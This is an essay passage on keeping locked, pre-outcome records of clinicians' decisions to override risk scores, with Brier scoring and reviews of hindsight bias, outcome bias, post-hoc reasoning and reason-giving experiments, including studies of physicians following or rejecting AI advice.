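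The remedy is to hide the outcome until the reviewer has finished grading. A Norwegian review of breech births, in which the baby comes bottom or feet first, used much of this procedure. *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery* (Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues, 2019) compared 19 hospital deliveries in which the baby died with 29 in which the baby survived. Two outside obstetricians read a summary of each delivery without learning the outcome. They noted any departures from the guidelines, judged whether the care was suboptimal and predicted whether the baby had lived. For every delivery, they also had to say whether, if the baby had died, a planned caesarean would have prevented the death. Because they answered this for the survivors too, the question did not reveal the outcome.

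All four reviewers found that every hospital delivery had followed the national guidelines, so compliance couldn't separate good care from bad. They judged care suboptimal in seven of the 19 deaths and two of the 29 survivals. However, these judgments came from a meeting that included two reviewers who had known the outcomes all along, one of whom had also written the summaries.

*Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* explains that someone who knows which treatment a patient received may overstate or understate parts of an event when summarizing it. The summary will then bias the committee that reads it, even if nobody tells its members about the treatment. Knowing the outcome of a case could slant a summary in the same way. A locked decision record avoids this because the reviewer can read what the doctor wrote before anyone knew how the case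 would end.

For the discharge, the reviewer would read the 3 March entry and ask whether the score had already accounted for the steady walk, whether the walk justified lowering the estimate from 30% to 15%, and whether Dr Lewis dismissed the option of another night in hospital too quickly. The reviewer would write a grade and their own forecast, lock both, and only then look at the outcome. The batch has to include patients who stayed well, because if a hospital reviews only its readmissions, every reviewer already knows the outcome.

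### Scoring overrides as a group

Grading can show whether the reasons were sensible, but not whether the forecasts were accurate. For that, the reviewer puts many overrides together.

Suppose a ward's doctors send home 100 patients whom the score puts at 30%, writing 10% each time, and 26 come back. A forecast of 10% misses by 0.9 for each patient who returns and by 0.1 for each who doesn't, so the doctors' Brier score is

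(26 × 0.9² + 74 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.218.

The formula's is

(26 × 0.7² + 74 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.194.

Lower is better, so the formula wins. The doctors would have won if fewer than 20 patients had come back, because 20% is halfway between the two forecasts.

The doctors could point out that 26 returns is fewer than the 30 expected. But if each patient's chance were 30%, 26 or fewer would come back about 22% of the time, so the result is little evidence of insight. The score may also overestimate risk. In *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, 13 of the 51 patients in the top LACE band came back, or 25%. If 26% of patients with a 30% score usually return, the doctors' patients did no better than usual. A reviewer would want to compare the doctors' patients with others who had the same score, but under the hospital's rule most of those others stayed an extra night, which may have changed their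 chances.

Whether the discharges were mistakes depends on the goals the doctors wrote down. Dr Lewis's entry allowed only a few extra points of readmission risk, so a 26% return rate across a group of such discharges would be hard to defend. The same rate wouldn't count against a doctor who had written "home for her husband's birthday, and we both accept the 30%".

In a small group of patients, the less accurate forecasts can get the better Brier score. With only 20 patients, the doctors have the better score if three or fewer come back, and four returns would make a tie. The chance of three or fewer is 87% if the doctors' 10% is right and 11% if the risk score's 30% is right. With 100 patients, the doctors would have the better Brier score more than 99% of the time if they were right and less than 1% of the time if the risk score was right. Dr Lewis's more cautious 15% is harder to tell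 apart from 30%. In a group of 20, forecasts of 15% would have the better Brier score 83% of the time if they were right and 24% of the time if the risk score was right.

These figures assume that one of the two forecasts is exactly right and that the patients' outcomes are independent, which they would not be during a flu outbreak. Evidence about one doctor also builds up slowly. A doctor who overrides the score twice a month needs more than four years to reach 100 cases. Ten such doctors together need five months, but their combined result describes the ward rather than any individual doctor.

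Recorded forecasts can also reveal errors that are easy to correct. Miller and colleagues asked clinicians at a teaching hospital to forecast readmission for 359 patients, of whom 22% came back. The senior doctors' forecasts averaged about 35%, and a doctor who is consistently 13 points too high can learn to subtract 13. The senior doctors still ranked patients reasonably well. In a pair where one patient came back and the other didn't, they would have given the returning patient the higher forecast about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for LACE, though that difference could be due to chance.

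Reviewers can also sort the results by recorded reason. In the same study, patients whom senior doctors described as having severe disease had about twice the odds of readmission, while the risk was not clearly higher for those described as having poor social support. The groups were small and came from one hospital, but the results suggest that Dr Lewis may have given too much weight to the daughter.

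### Decision journals

People recorded their expectations long before hospitals had scores. The management writer Peter Drucker traced the practice to Jesuit priests and Calvinist pastors. In a passage quoted in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal*, he says they wrote down what they expected from an important decision and compared it with the actual results nine months later. Drucker recommended the same exercise in *Managing Oneself*, comparing the results after nine or 12 months. He says there that he has done this for 15 to 20 years, but in the passage about the priests he says 50, a discrepancy that dated notes could resolve.

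The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave similar advice to the investor Michael Mauboussin. According to The Week's *How your organization can improve decision-making*, when Mauboussin asked how people can improve their performance, Kahneman told him to buy a very cheap notebook and keep track of his decisions. Each entry should include what will govern the outcome, what the writer expects to happen and why, and can also include how confident the writer is in the forecast.

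Later templates are more detailed. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Keeping A Decision Journal* has a line for the writer's confidence as a percentage and a separate form for reflecting on the outcome. Farnam Street's *Decision Journal* has space for the alternatives, why the writer rejected them, and a probability for each possible outcome. It also warns that vague words leave "wiggle room".

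| Field | Kahneman's notebook | Alliance for Decision Education | Farnam Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation as shown | No | No | No |
| Main goal and goal traded | No | No | Only as part of the problem |
| Information a formula lacked | No | No | Optional "unique advantages or insights" |
| Alternatives rejected | No | Yes, without reasons | Yes, with reasons |
| Probability | Optional | Yes | Yes, for each outcome |
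| Date for checking | No | No | No |
| What would count as wrong | No | No | No |

Omitting these fields makes sense for someone choosing alone, who may have no formula to override and nobody else to convince. But without a written goal or definition of failure, even an honest writer can look back on a disappointing result and decide it was what they wanted. Both templates also have a field for the writer's feelings, which a hospital might reasonably leave out.

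Quartz's *The secret to making better decisions in the future* describes two partners in an investment fund who keep a decision record. When they can't agree on an important decision, they write down each partner's position, what they did and how it turned out. Each has a reason to notice if the other's account changes.

### Which decisions deserve an entry

Writing a full entry for every override would take too long. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They also estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients accepts, changes or rejects hundreds of recommendations a week. At three minutes each, 100 full entries would take five hours.

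Even forecasts alone are hard to collect. In Miller and colleagues' study, a trained medical student tried to collect every survey in person, but the nurses' forecasts were missing for 117 of the 359 patients.

A full entry is worth the time when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, or when a colleague objects. Stopping life support against a guideline warrants one. For frequent overrides with visible outcomes, a short entry with the goal, one reason, a probability and a date is enough for scoring, if the computer adds the recommendation automatically. Most early discharges would fall into this group. An alert about a trivial drug interaction needs no entry, and if doctors dismiss it nine times out of ten, the hospital should probably change the alert.

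The Alliance for Decision Education advises people to reserve their journals for decisions that give them pause. That works for a private notebook, but it would make a hospital's count unreliable, because doctors could write entries only when they felt confident. The hospital should decide in advance which kinds of override need a short entry and which need a full one. It could also have the computer select one in ten short entries at random and require the full version of those before the patient leaves. It would also help to record a few forecasts for patients whose doctors followed the score, to show whether a doctor's 10% is usually reliable or only appears when the doctor wants to override.

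In an emergency, the entry has to wait. The doctor can dictate it an hour later and label it as late. It still counts as a decision record if nobody yet knows how the patient will do.

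## Experiments on how outcomes change memory, blame and stated reasons

People who have to explain an override usually know how the case ended, and so do the people listening. Psychologists have studied the effects of that knowledge since the 1970s, mostly by giving different people the same story with different endings.

### Remembering a forecast after the result

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) reports the first of these experiments, which used 150-word accounts of events that the readers were unlikely to know. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814 and had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group of students read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave a different ending to each group as the true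 one, so three of them were told a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and students who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, in six runs of the experiment covering four events. In every one, students gave an ending a higher average probability when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points overall. Learning that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. If the odds given by the doctor who discharged the patient shifted by the same factor, a 15% chance of readmission would later look like 26%, above the hospital's threshold for keeping her.

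The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The students rated how much each fact had mattered on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1 and those who knew no ending gave it 4.3. The students who knew no ending rated the small size of the Gurkha force most important, at 6.0, but those who thought the British had won gave it only 4.4. In the same way, a patient's steady walk could come to seem more important during a month of good news, without anyone inventing anything.

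Some of this could be sensible learning, as Fischhoff concedes, since a British victory is evidence of how strong the British were. He asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still gave the reported ending 9.2 points more than uninformed students had, and the small drop from 10.8 could easily be chance. Another 94 students guessed the answers of people who hadn't known the ending, as a reviewer does when trying to see a case as the doctor saw it. Students who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that ending than students who didn't.

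None of these students had made a forecast beforehand. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) collected forecasts from Israeli students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. For each trip, the students estimated the chances of 15 possible events, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to reproduce their original estimates, and then to say which events had happened.

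For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% in a different group after three to six months, a difference of borderline significance. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had.

Writing down a forecast did little to prevent these errors. Students who had made no forecast, and could only guess what they would have said, made much the same errors. The researchers could detect the errors only because they still had the original questionnaires. A doctor who writes "15%" and never looks at it again is in the same position as the students who wrote forecasts, so anyone discussing the case needs to have the entry in front of them.

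The errors also hid how often the students had been wrong. The students reported that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance did happen, but according to the estimates they remembered, they had hardly ever been badly surprised. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence cites the study in a text on analysts' biases and remarks that analysts, too, rarely appear very surprised by events they follow.

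In 1981 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues tested 75 physicians. Fifteen read a case history and gave a probability for each of four diagnoses. The other 60 were split into four groups, each told that a different diagnosis was correct, and gave the probabilities they would have assigned without knowing this. The effect was clearest for the two diagnoses that the first group had thought least likely. Physicians told that one of these was correct said they would have given it a far higher probability than the first group did. The study used a single case and small groups, but Fischhoff had also found that unlikely outcomes shifted people's judgements most.

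The average effect across later studies is modest. A 1991 meta-analysis of 122 studies by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham found a correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. In 2004, Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a person who knows the outcome would give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if knowing made no difference. In 2021, Jieying Chen and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a larger average effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

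Professional experience does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reports that a 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among experts, but a 2004 meta-analysis that defined expertise more strictly found no relation between expertise and bias.

### Altered memory, reconstruction and motive

One explanation psychologists have proposed for these errors is that the outcome alters the memory itself. People connect new information with what they already know, which strengthens the facts that fit the outcome and leaves the others inactive. Fischhoff favoured this kind of explanation because it would explain why people don't notice the change.

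Another explanation is that people no longer remember the forecast and have to reconstruct it. They start from what they believe now and adjust for what they didn't know then, but they adjust too little. Fischhoff and Beyth explained their results this way. The two processes can work together, but Roese and Vohs conclude that failures of recall contribute less to the bias than absorbing new information does. If they are right, urging a doctor to try harder to remember would do little. The written figure helps under either explanation, because nobody has to remember or reconstruct it.

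Motives also affect hindsight bias. People like to think that the world is predictable, which should increase the bias, but they also want to avoid blame, which is easier if nobody could have seen a bad outcome coming. Several studies that Roese and Vohs review found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones. Others found the opposite. When Benjamin Netanyahu lost Israel's 1999 election, for example, his supporters thought the result had been more predictable than his opponents did.

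Roese and Vohs suggest that the difference may depend on control. People responsible for a bad result tend to say it was unforeseeable, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. After a readmission, the doctor and the doctor's manager may therefore misremember the risk in opposite directions. A recorded estimate of 15% would contradict both a doctor who says nobody could have expected the readmission and a manager who says it was obvious.

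### Judging the same decision by different endings

A reviewer can remember the risk correctly and still blame the doctor for bad luck. This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, beyond what the outcome reveals about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* when an outcome is fair evidence about a decision. A colleague who knows only that a patient was readmitted has some reason to suspect a poor decision, because the doctor may have known, or ignored, something the colleague can't see. Once the colleague knows everything relevant that the doctor knew, the outcome provides no further evidence. A full decision record would therefore remove the main legitimate reason for judging an override by its result.

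Baron and Hershey's experiments found that people judge a decision partly by its outcome even when they have all the relevant information. In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would end the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. Students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all matched pairs of successes and failures, they rated the success higher 44% of the time and the failure higher 9% of the time. The other ratings were equal, often because students remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

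Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favoured decisions that had turned out well. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher on average.

Students might suspect that a real physician knew more than the description included, so Baron and Hershey also used simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the safe $200 higher when the gamble would have paid nothing (15.1) than when it would have paid $300 (9.3). Someone who overrides a recommendation can face the same comparison when it becomes clear what following the recommendation would have achieved.

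In the last experiment, participants rated the worse decision more favourably. Each of 111 students imagined another student drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown proportion of red cards. In one version, the other student drew red from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one, although the red card had made the unknown deck look more promising. The switch won. In another version, the student drew black from the unknown deck and sensibly switched, but lost. After the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

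The first experiment was very small, but a larger one later found the same effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave each of 692 people online one version of the heart operation, so nobody could compare the endings. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. Because no group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

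The new sample raises a doubt about calling the effect a bias. Most of Baron and Hershey's students agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but only 44 of the 705 people in the new sample did. The rest may have been applying a standard they believed in, although they were asked about it after giving their rating, so some may have been defending that rating. The 44 who said outcomes shouldn't count were still influenced by them, giving an average rating of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

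The participants also explained their ratings, and only 116 of the 705 explanations cited the outcome. When the physician had made the decision, 29 of 175 people raised ethical concerns after a failure, compared with 16 of 177 after a success. The difference is small, but the physician's conduct was identical in both versions.

### When the judges are doctors

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) ran a similar test on 112 practising anesthesiologists, who might review such cases at work. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked the anesthesiologists to judge the care. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's report *Mortality/Morbidity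 Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

The share of "appropriate" ratings for care fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Because the researchers changed the outcomes in both directions, the result can't be due to worse care in the cases that really ended in permanent injury.

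A reviewer could defend some of this shift. Case summaries leave things out, and a permanent injury might suggest that something in the operating room was worse than the summary indicates. Reviewers could also answer that the care was impossible to judge, so some of the lost approval may not have been criticism. Still, a shift of about 30 points is a lot to attribute to guesses about missing details. The shift also fits the results for supervisors of trainee GPs, who rated identical decisions about one point lower out of ten when the patient did badly.

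A bad outcome may affect ratings of care less when the care was clearly good. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), 191 doctors, most of them emergency physicians, judged four cases. They rated the care lower after a bad outcome in three cases, but not in the case of a patient with a headache, whose care the researchers had designed to be excellent. An override is rarely so clear, because the reviewer has to decide whether the doctor's reason for departing from the recommendation was good enough.

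In a University of Iowa study led by Arthur Hartz, changing a patient's outcome barely affected whether doctors said they would have referred the patient to a specialist, but changing the symptoms had a substantial effect. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* reports that researchers sent Iowa doctors one-page summaries of malpractice cases, and 219 of 350 community family physicians replied. Most of the doctors supported a colleague whose patient had died of a heart attack after unusual symptoms. In another case, 80% faulted a colleague who had been slow to diagnose appendicitis, although the patient survived.

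The results may differ because Hartz asked about one specific action, which a doctor can judge from the symptoms, while Caplan and colleagues asked for an overall verdict on the care. The Iowa summaries also quoted expert witnesses from both sides, so reviewers saw arguments for and against a referral whatever the outcome. Asking reviewers what they would have done might therefore reduce outcome bias, but not necessarily hindsight bias, since Arkes's physicians showed it when describing what they themselves would have thought. Only three of Hartz's seven summaries were altered versions of real cases, so the survey is limited evidence against the larger body of results.

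### Mock juries and rejected AI advice

Jurors in a negligence case are supposed to judge what was reasonable at the time, but they nearly always know that something went wrong. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others were told that a flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. In the first group, 24% thought the precaution was worth taking, while 57% of the second group found the city negligent.

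In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a case in which an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dosage, and the physician followed or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dosage, participants judged the physician more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dosage, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dosage did not similarly improve participants' judgment of the physician.

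*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a similar experiment in more than one country. Lay participants acted as jurors and physicians as medical experts. The researchers told both groups that the treatment decision had caused the patient's decline, and asked whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. As in the 2021 experiment, following the AI could reduce a physician's liability.

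Radiology is a simpler example because a scan either shows the disease or doesn't. In a 2025 study by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

This extra blame may be reasonable rather than a bias, because the radiologist had the AI's warning at the time and a juror may fairly ask why the radiologist rejected it. Whether rejecting it was reasonable depends on how often the AI raises false alarms, and jurors were more lenient when they learned its error rate. If nine in ten of its flags are wrong, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right, but a juror who sees only the flag that was correct can't know that. Someone recording an override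 would do well to note the system's error rate at the time.

Every patient in the AI experiments came to harm, so the experiments can't show how much the harm itself contributed to the blame. They show what a physician who is sued after an override might face, although the participants read short summaries alone, without lawyers or discussion with other jurors.

### Reasons that people supply afterwards

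People can also be wrong about their own reasons when no outcome is involved. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. In one of their own studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

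Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. A doctor who sent a patient home on a general impression could sincerely say it was because the patient walked steadily, since that is a good reason to send someone home.

Critics have replied that the shoppers may have been right. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that shoppers who inspect the pairs from left to right and prefer the latest one unless it looks worse will usually choose the last. Position then affects the choice only by setting the order of inspection, and a shopper who says the last pair seemed at least as good is describing what happened. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts fairly accurately while having them, but are unreliable when asked later why they did something. If so, a reason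 a doctor writes down while deciding is better evidence than one given a month later, though it may still leave out influences the doctor never noticed.

In a 2005 study of *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in at most about a quarter when later reports of suspicion were included. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for real choices.

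Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, and some participants may have noticed the switch but been too polite to mention it. The same group later repeated the switch with opinions that people care about more. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, they secretly reversed two of each person's answers. About two-thirds of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many argued for it.

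These experiments show that a fluent, specific explanation is poor evidence that someone decided for that reason, because people can produce one for a decision they never made. They don't show that most reasons are invented. In the trials without a trick, people may well have chosen the face for the reason they gave. The experiments also suggest a danger in relying on records that someone can alter, because a doctor who reads a changed entry may sincerely defend it.

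### How political experts explained failed forecasts

A discharge is a real decision by someone with a reputation to protect, so Philip Tetlock's research on political experts is a closer comparison. From the 1980s, Tetlock collected forecasts from specialists on questions such as whether the Communist Party would keep power in the Soviet Union and whether Quebec would leave Canada. He returned to them once the answers were known. Many whose forecasts had failed still thought their reasoning had been sound. Some who had expected the Soviet hardliners to hold on pointed out that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

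Tetlock identified seven such defences. A doctor who had forecast that a patient would stay well could adapt all of them after a readmission:

| Defence | The doctor's version |
|---|---|
| The conditions for the forecast weren't met | I assumed her daughter would stay, and she left. |
| Something unforeseeable intervened | She caught a chest infection. |
| It almost came true | One phone call to the clinic would have kept her at home. |
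| Only the timing was wrong | She was well for the fortnight that mattered. |
| Such things can't be predicted | Nobody can say how a frail patient will do. |
| It was the right mistake to make | Better to send a few home too early than keep everyone in. |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | I said 15%, not zero. |

Tetlock had asked the experts in advance how likely each result would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He could therefore check whether they changed their standards after the outcome. As an invented example, suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view and says that an event has a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. If the event happens, her odds of being right should fall from 4:1 to 4:3, leaving her 57% sure. Tetlock found that experts who had been wrong lowered their confidence much less than they should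 have, given their own earlier estimates. Those who relied more on the defences changed their minds less.

Any of the defences may be true. The Moscow coup might have succeeded, and events with a 15% chance do happen. But experts whose forecasts had failed used these arguments far more than those whose forecasts had come true, which is evidence of bias. Someone who had correctly predicted the end of Communist rule could also have said that the coup nearly proved them wrong, but the successful forecasters showed much less interest in near misses.

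Dr Lewis's full entry from the discharge example would rule out several of the seven excuses. For example, it listed the daughter's early departure as a sign that the decision was wrong, so Dr Lewis couldn't later use her departure as an excuse. The entry could not rule out "I said 15%, not zero", or the claim that a phone call would have prevented the admission.

### From the laboratory to a real override

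Most of these experiments used short written cases, and people may not respond to them as they would at work. A 2007 research protocol, *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use of treatments?*, cites evidence that physicians' answers to written cases generally match how they manage simulated patients with the same problem, but it describes the link to real practice as unclear. That evidence also concerns choosing a treatment, which is easier to imitate on paper than responding to a complaint about a treatment.

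The experiments also isolate processes that occur together on a ward. Baron and Hershey's participants judged other people's decisions, Fischhoff and Beyth's students had nothing to lose by remembering a low forecast, and Johansson's participants had made no decision that could harm anyone. A doctor defending an override recalls a forecast, judges a decision and explains a reason all at once, possibly with a lawyer's advice. Fear of blame could make the distortions larger. They could also be smaller, because the doctor knew the patient, thought about her for longer than a student spends on a 150-word passage, and has notes and colleagues to correct a false memory.

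For these reasons, nobody can correct a doctor's memory by subtracting a figure such as the 10.8 points in Fischhoff's experiment. An average effect also cannot show that a particular doctor's account is false, so the doctor who says that the steady walk decided the matter may be right.

A hospital that keeps locked decision records could measure the problem among its own staff. A month after a set of overrides, before anyone reopens the entries, it could ask each doctor what probability they wrote, what the main goal was and which fact mattered most. Comparing the answers with the entries would repeat the Nixon study with real patients. It would also show whether doctors' memories of their goals and reasons change as their memories of probabilities do, and whether those memories change more when the patient has come back.

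## Experiments on stating reasons and criteria first

If Dr Lewis writes down a goal and a reason before the patient goes home, Dr Lewis may remember the forecast more accurately. Having to give a reason may also lead to a better decision, and a reviewer may judge the discharge by the goal set that day instead of picking one later. Researchers have mostly studied these three effects separately, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. For example, a prompt to give a reason could prevent many needless prescriptions without producing any reason a reviewer could use.

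### Remembering the forecast

Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?*, asked biology students 88 questions with numerical answers, such as how long a hundred-mark banknote is. For half the questions, the students also wrote a few words explaining their estimate. One student explained that the note was as long as two forefingers. A week later, after learning the correct answers, the students tried to reproduce their original estimates.

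The researchers measured how far each recollection had shifted towards the truth. If *O* is the original answer, *R* the recollection and *C* the correct answer, the bias in per cent is

100 × (*O* − *R*) / (*O* − *C*).

If a student guessed that the note was 15 cm long, learned that it was 15.9 cm and then remembered guessing 15.3 cm, the remembered guess had moved a third of the way toward the true length, a bias of 33%. Among the 59 students with usable data, the bias was typically about 12% for answers without a written reason and 3% for answers with one.

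It was largest, at 22%, when students had written no reason, had seen the correct answer just before trying to recall their own and had no reward for accuracy. The researchers had promised some students an extra 25 marks if they were among the three best at recalling their answers. The reward helped only with answers that had no written reason. Hell and colleagues infer that the original memory was weak but recoverable with enough effort.

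Writing a reason also made the students spend longer on each question, and the extra time may have strengthened their memory. A hospital might not care whether the writing or the time helped, since doctors who write reasons also spend the extra time. A bigger limitation is that misjudging a banknote is unlikely to embarrass anyone.

Davies (1987), in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective*, got a less encouraging result. As Hell and colleagues describe the study, people read about psychology experiments, and half of them wrote down their thoughts, especially reasons why each experiment might turn out one way or another. Two weeks later, everyone judged how likely the results would have seemed beforehand. Those who had made notes showed as much hindsight bias as the others.

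The banknote students had to recall a number they had written, while Davies's participants had to work out what they would have said if someone had asked. Reasons may therefore help people remember a forecast they made, but not help them work out what they would have forecast. A doctor who writes "steady on her feet, daughter at home" in a decision record, but no probability, is closer to Davies's participants.

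Davies concluded that attempts to reduce the bias should focus on what people do after the outcome. Poulton (1994), however, writes in *Behavioral Decision Theory* that asking people for a reason reduces the bias, whether they are asked when they make the forecast or at the time of recall, and that merely warning them that they will have to give one also reduces it.

In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues tested an exercise of the second kind on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some were told which diagnosis was correct and then gave the probabilities they would have assigned without knowing it. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to write one reason why each diagnosis might be right, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Because they wrote these reasons after learning the answer, the result supports using the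 exercise in later reviews, not in records made at the time of the decision. For example, a manager who knows that a patient came back could begin by writing down why the patient might have stayed well.

Better memory matters mainly when doctors discuss a case without the entry in front of them.

### Choosing criteria before knowing whom they favour

In 2005, the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise but poorly educated or well educated but short of street experience. People rated education as more important for the job when they read about an educated man than when they read about a streetwise one. A woman's background had no such effect on the ratings. People changed their view of what the job required, not of the applicants' strengths. For a women's studies post, people adjusted the requirements in favour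 of women.

In the last of their three studies, Uhlmann and Cohen had some people commit to the hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared among them.

Other researchers have found that people shift criteria in the same way. In 2004, Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked men to choose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. About three-quarters chose the better-educated candidate when that candidate was the man, but fewer than half did when it was the woman. Gordon Hodson and colleagues reported in 2002 that more prejudiced students weighed a black applicant's mixed credentials in ways that justified rejecting him.

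There is less evidence for the remedy than for the problem. Uhlmann and Cohen tested commitment in only one study, on an imaginary hiring decision, and their participants committed to criteria before they had a favourite candidate, whereas Dr Lewis meets the patient before writing the entry. Writing it that morning prevents Dr Lewis from choosing a goal to suit the outcome, but not from choosing one to justify a discharge already decided on. To follow the experiment more closely, the ward's doctors would have to agree, before meeting the patient, which goals can justify sending home someone above the 25% threshold and how much extra risk each goal is worth.

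### Asking for a reason before a change

In a 2000 experiment, Paul Goodwin studied a problem close to that of overrides. Participants forecast sales with the help of a statistical forecast that ignored occasional special events, such as promotions. Changing the forecast made sense when there was a special event, the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, but usually made it less accurate when there wasn't. When participants had to request a change explicitly and give a reason for it, they made fewer needless changes but were not noticeably less willing to make useful ones.

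Requiring people to give reasons can also improve how they respond to AI advice. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students at a US university write a short proposal for a data analysis. An AI model then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four flawed by design. One flawed suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references. The main comparison included 129 students, who all accepted or rejected each suggestion separately. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to also write a brief reason for every decision.

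| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the average sound suggestion | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted the average flawed suggestion | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons made the right choice on a little over 72% of suggestions, compared with 58% for those who did not. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions. That increase could be chance, but it is good evidence that they had not simply become more suspicious of every suggestion.

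Many of the reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote only a vague phrase such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same few words next to several suggestions. Students also often made the right decision for the wrong reason, and a reviewer who saw only the decisions would give them the same credit as students who reasoned well. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their argument or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 questioned whether the theory was true.

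Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of spending more time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who gave reasons typically spent about five minutes on their decisions, and the others about two. Also, half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than a current AI model would normally produce. With fewer bad suggestions to catch, the same care would prevent fewer mistakes.

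### Prompts in doctors' software

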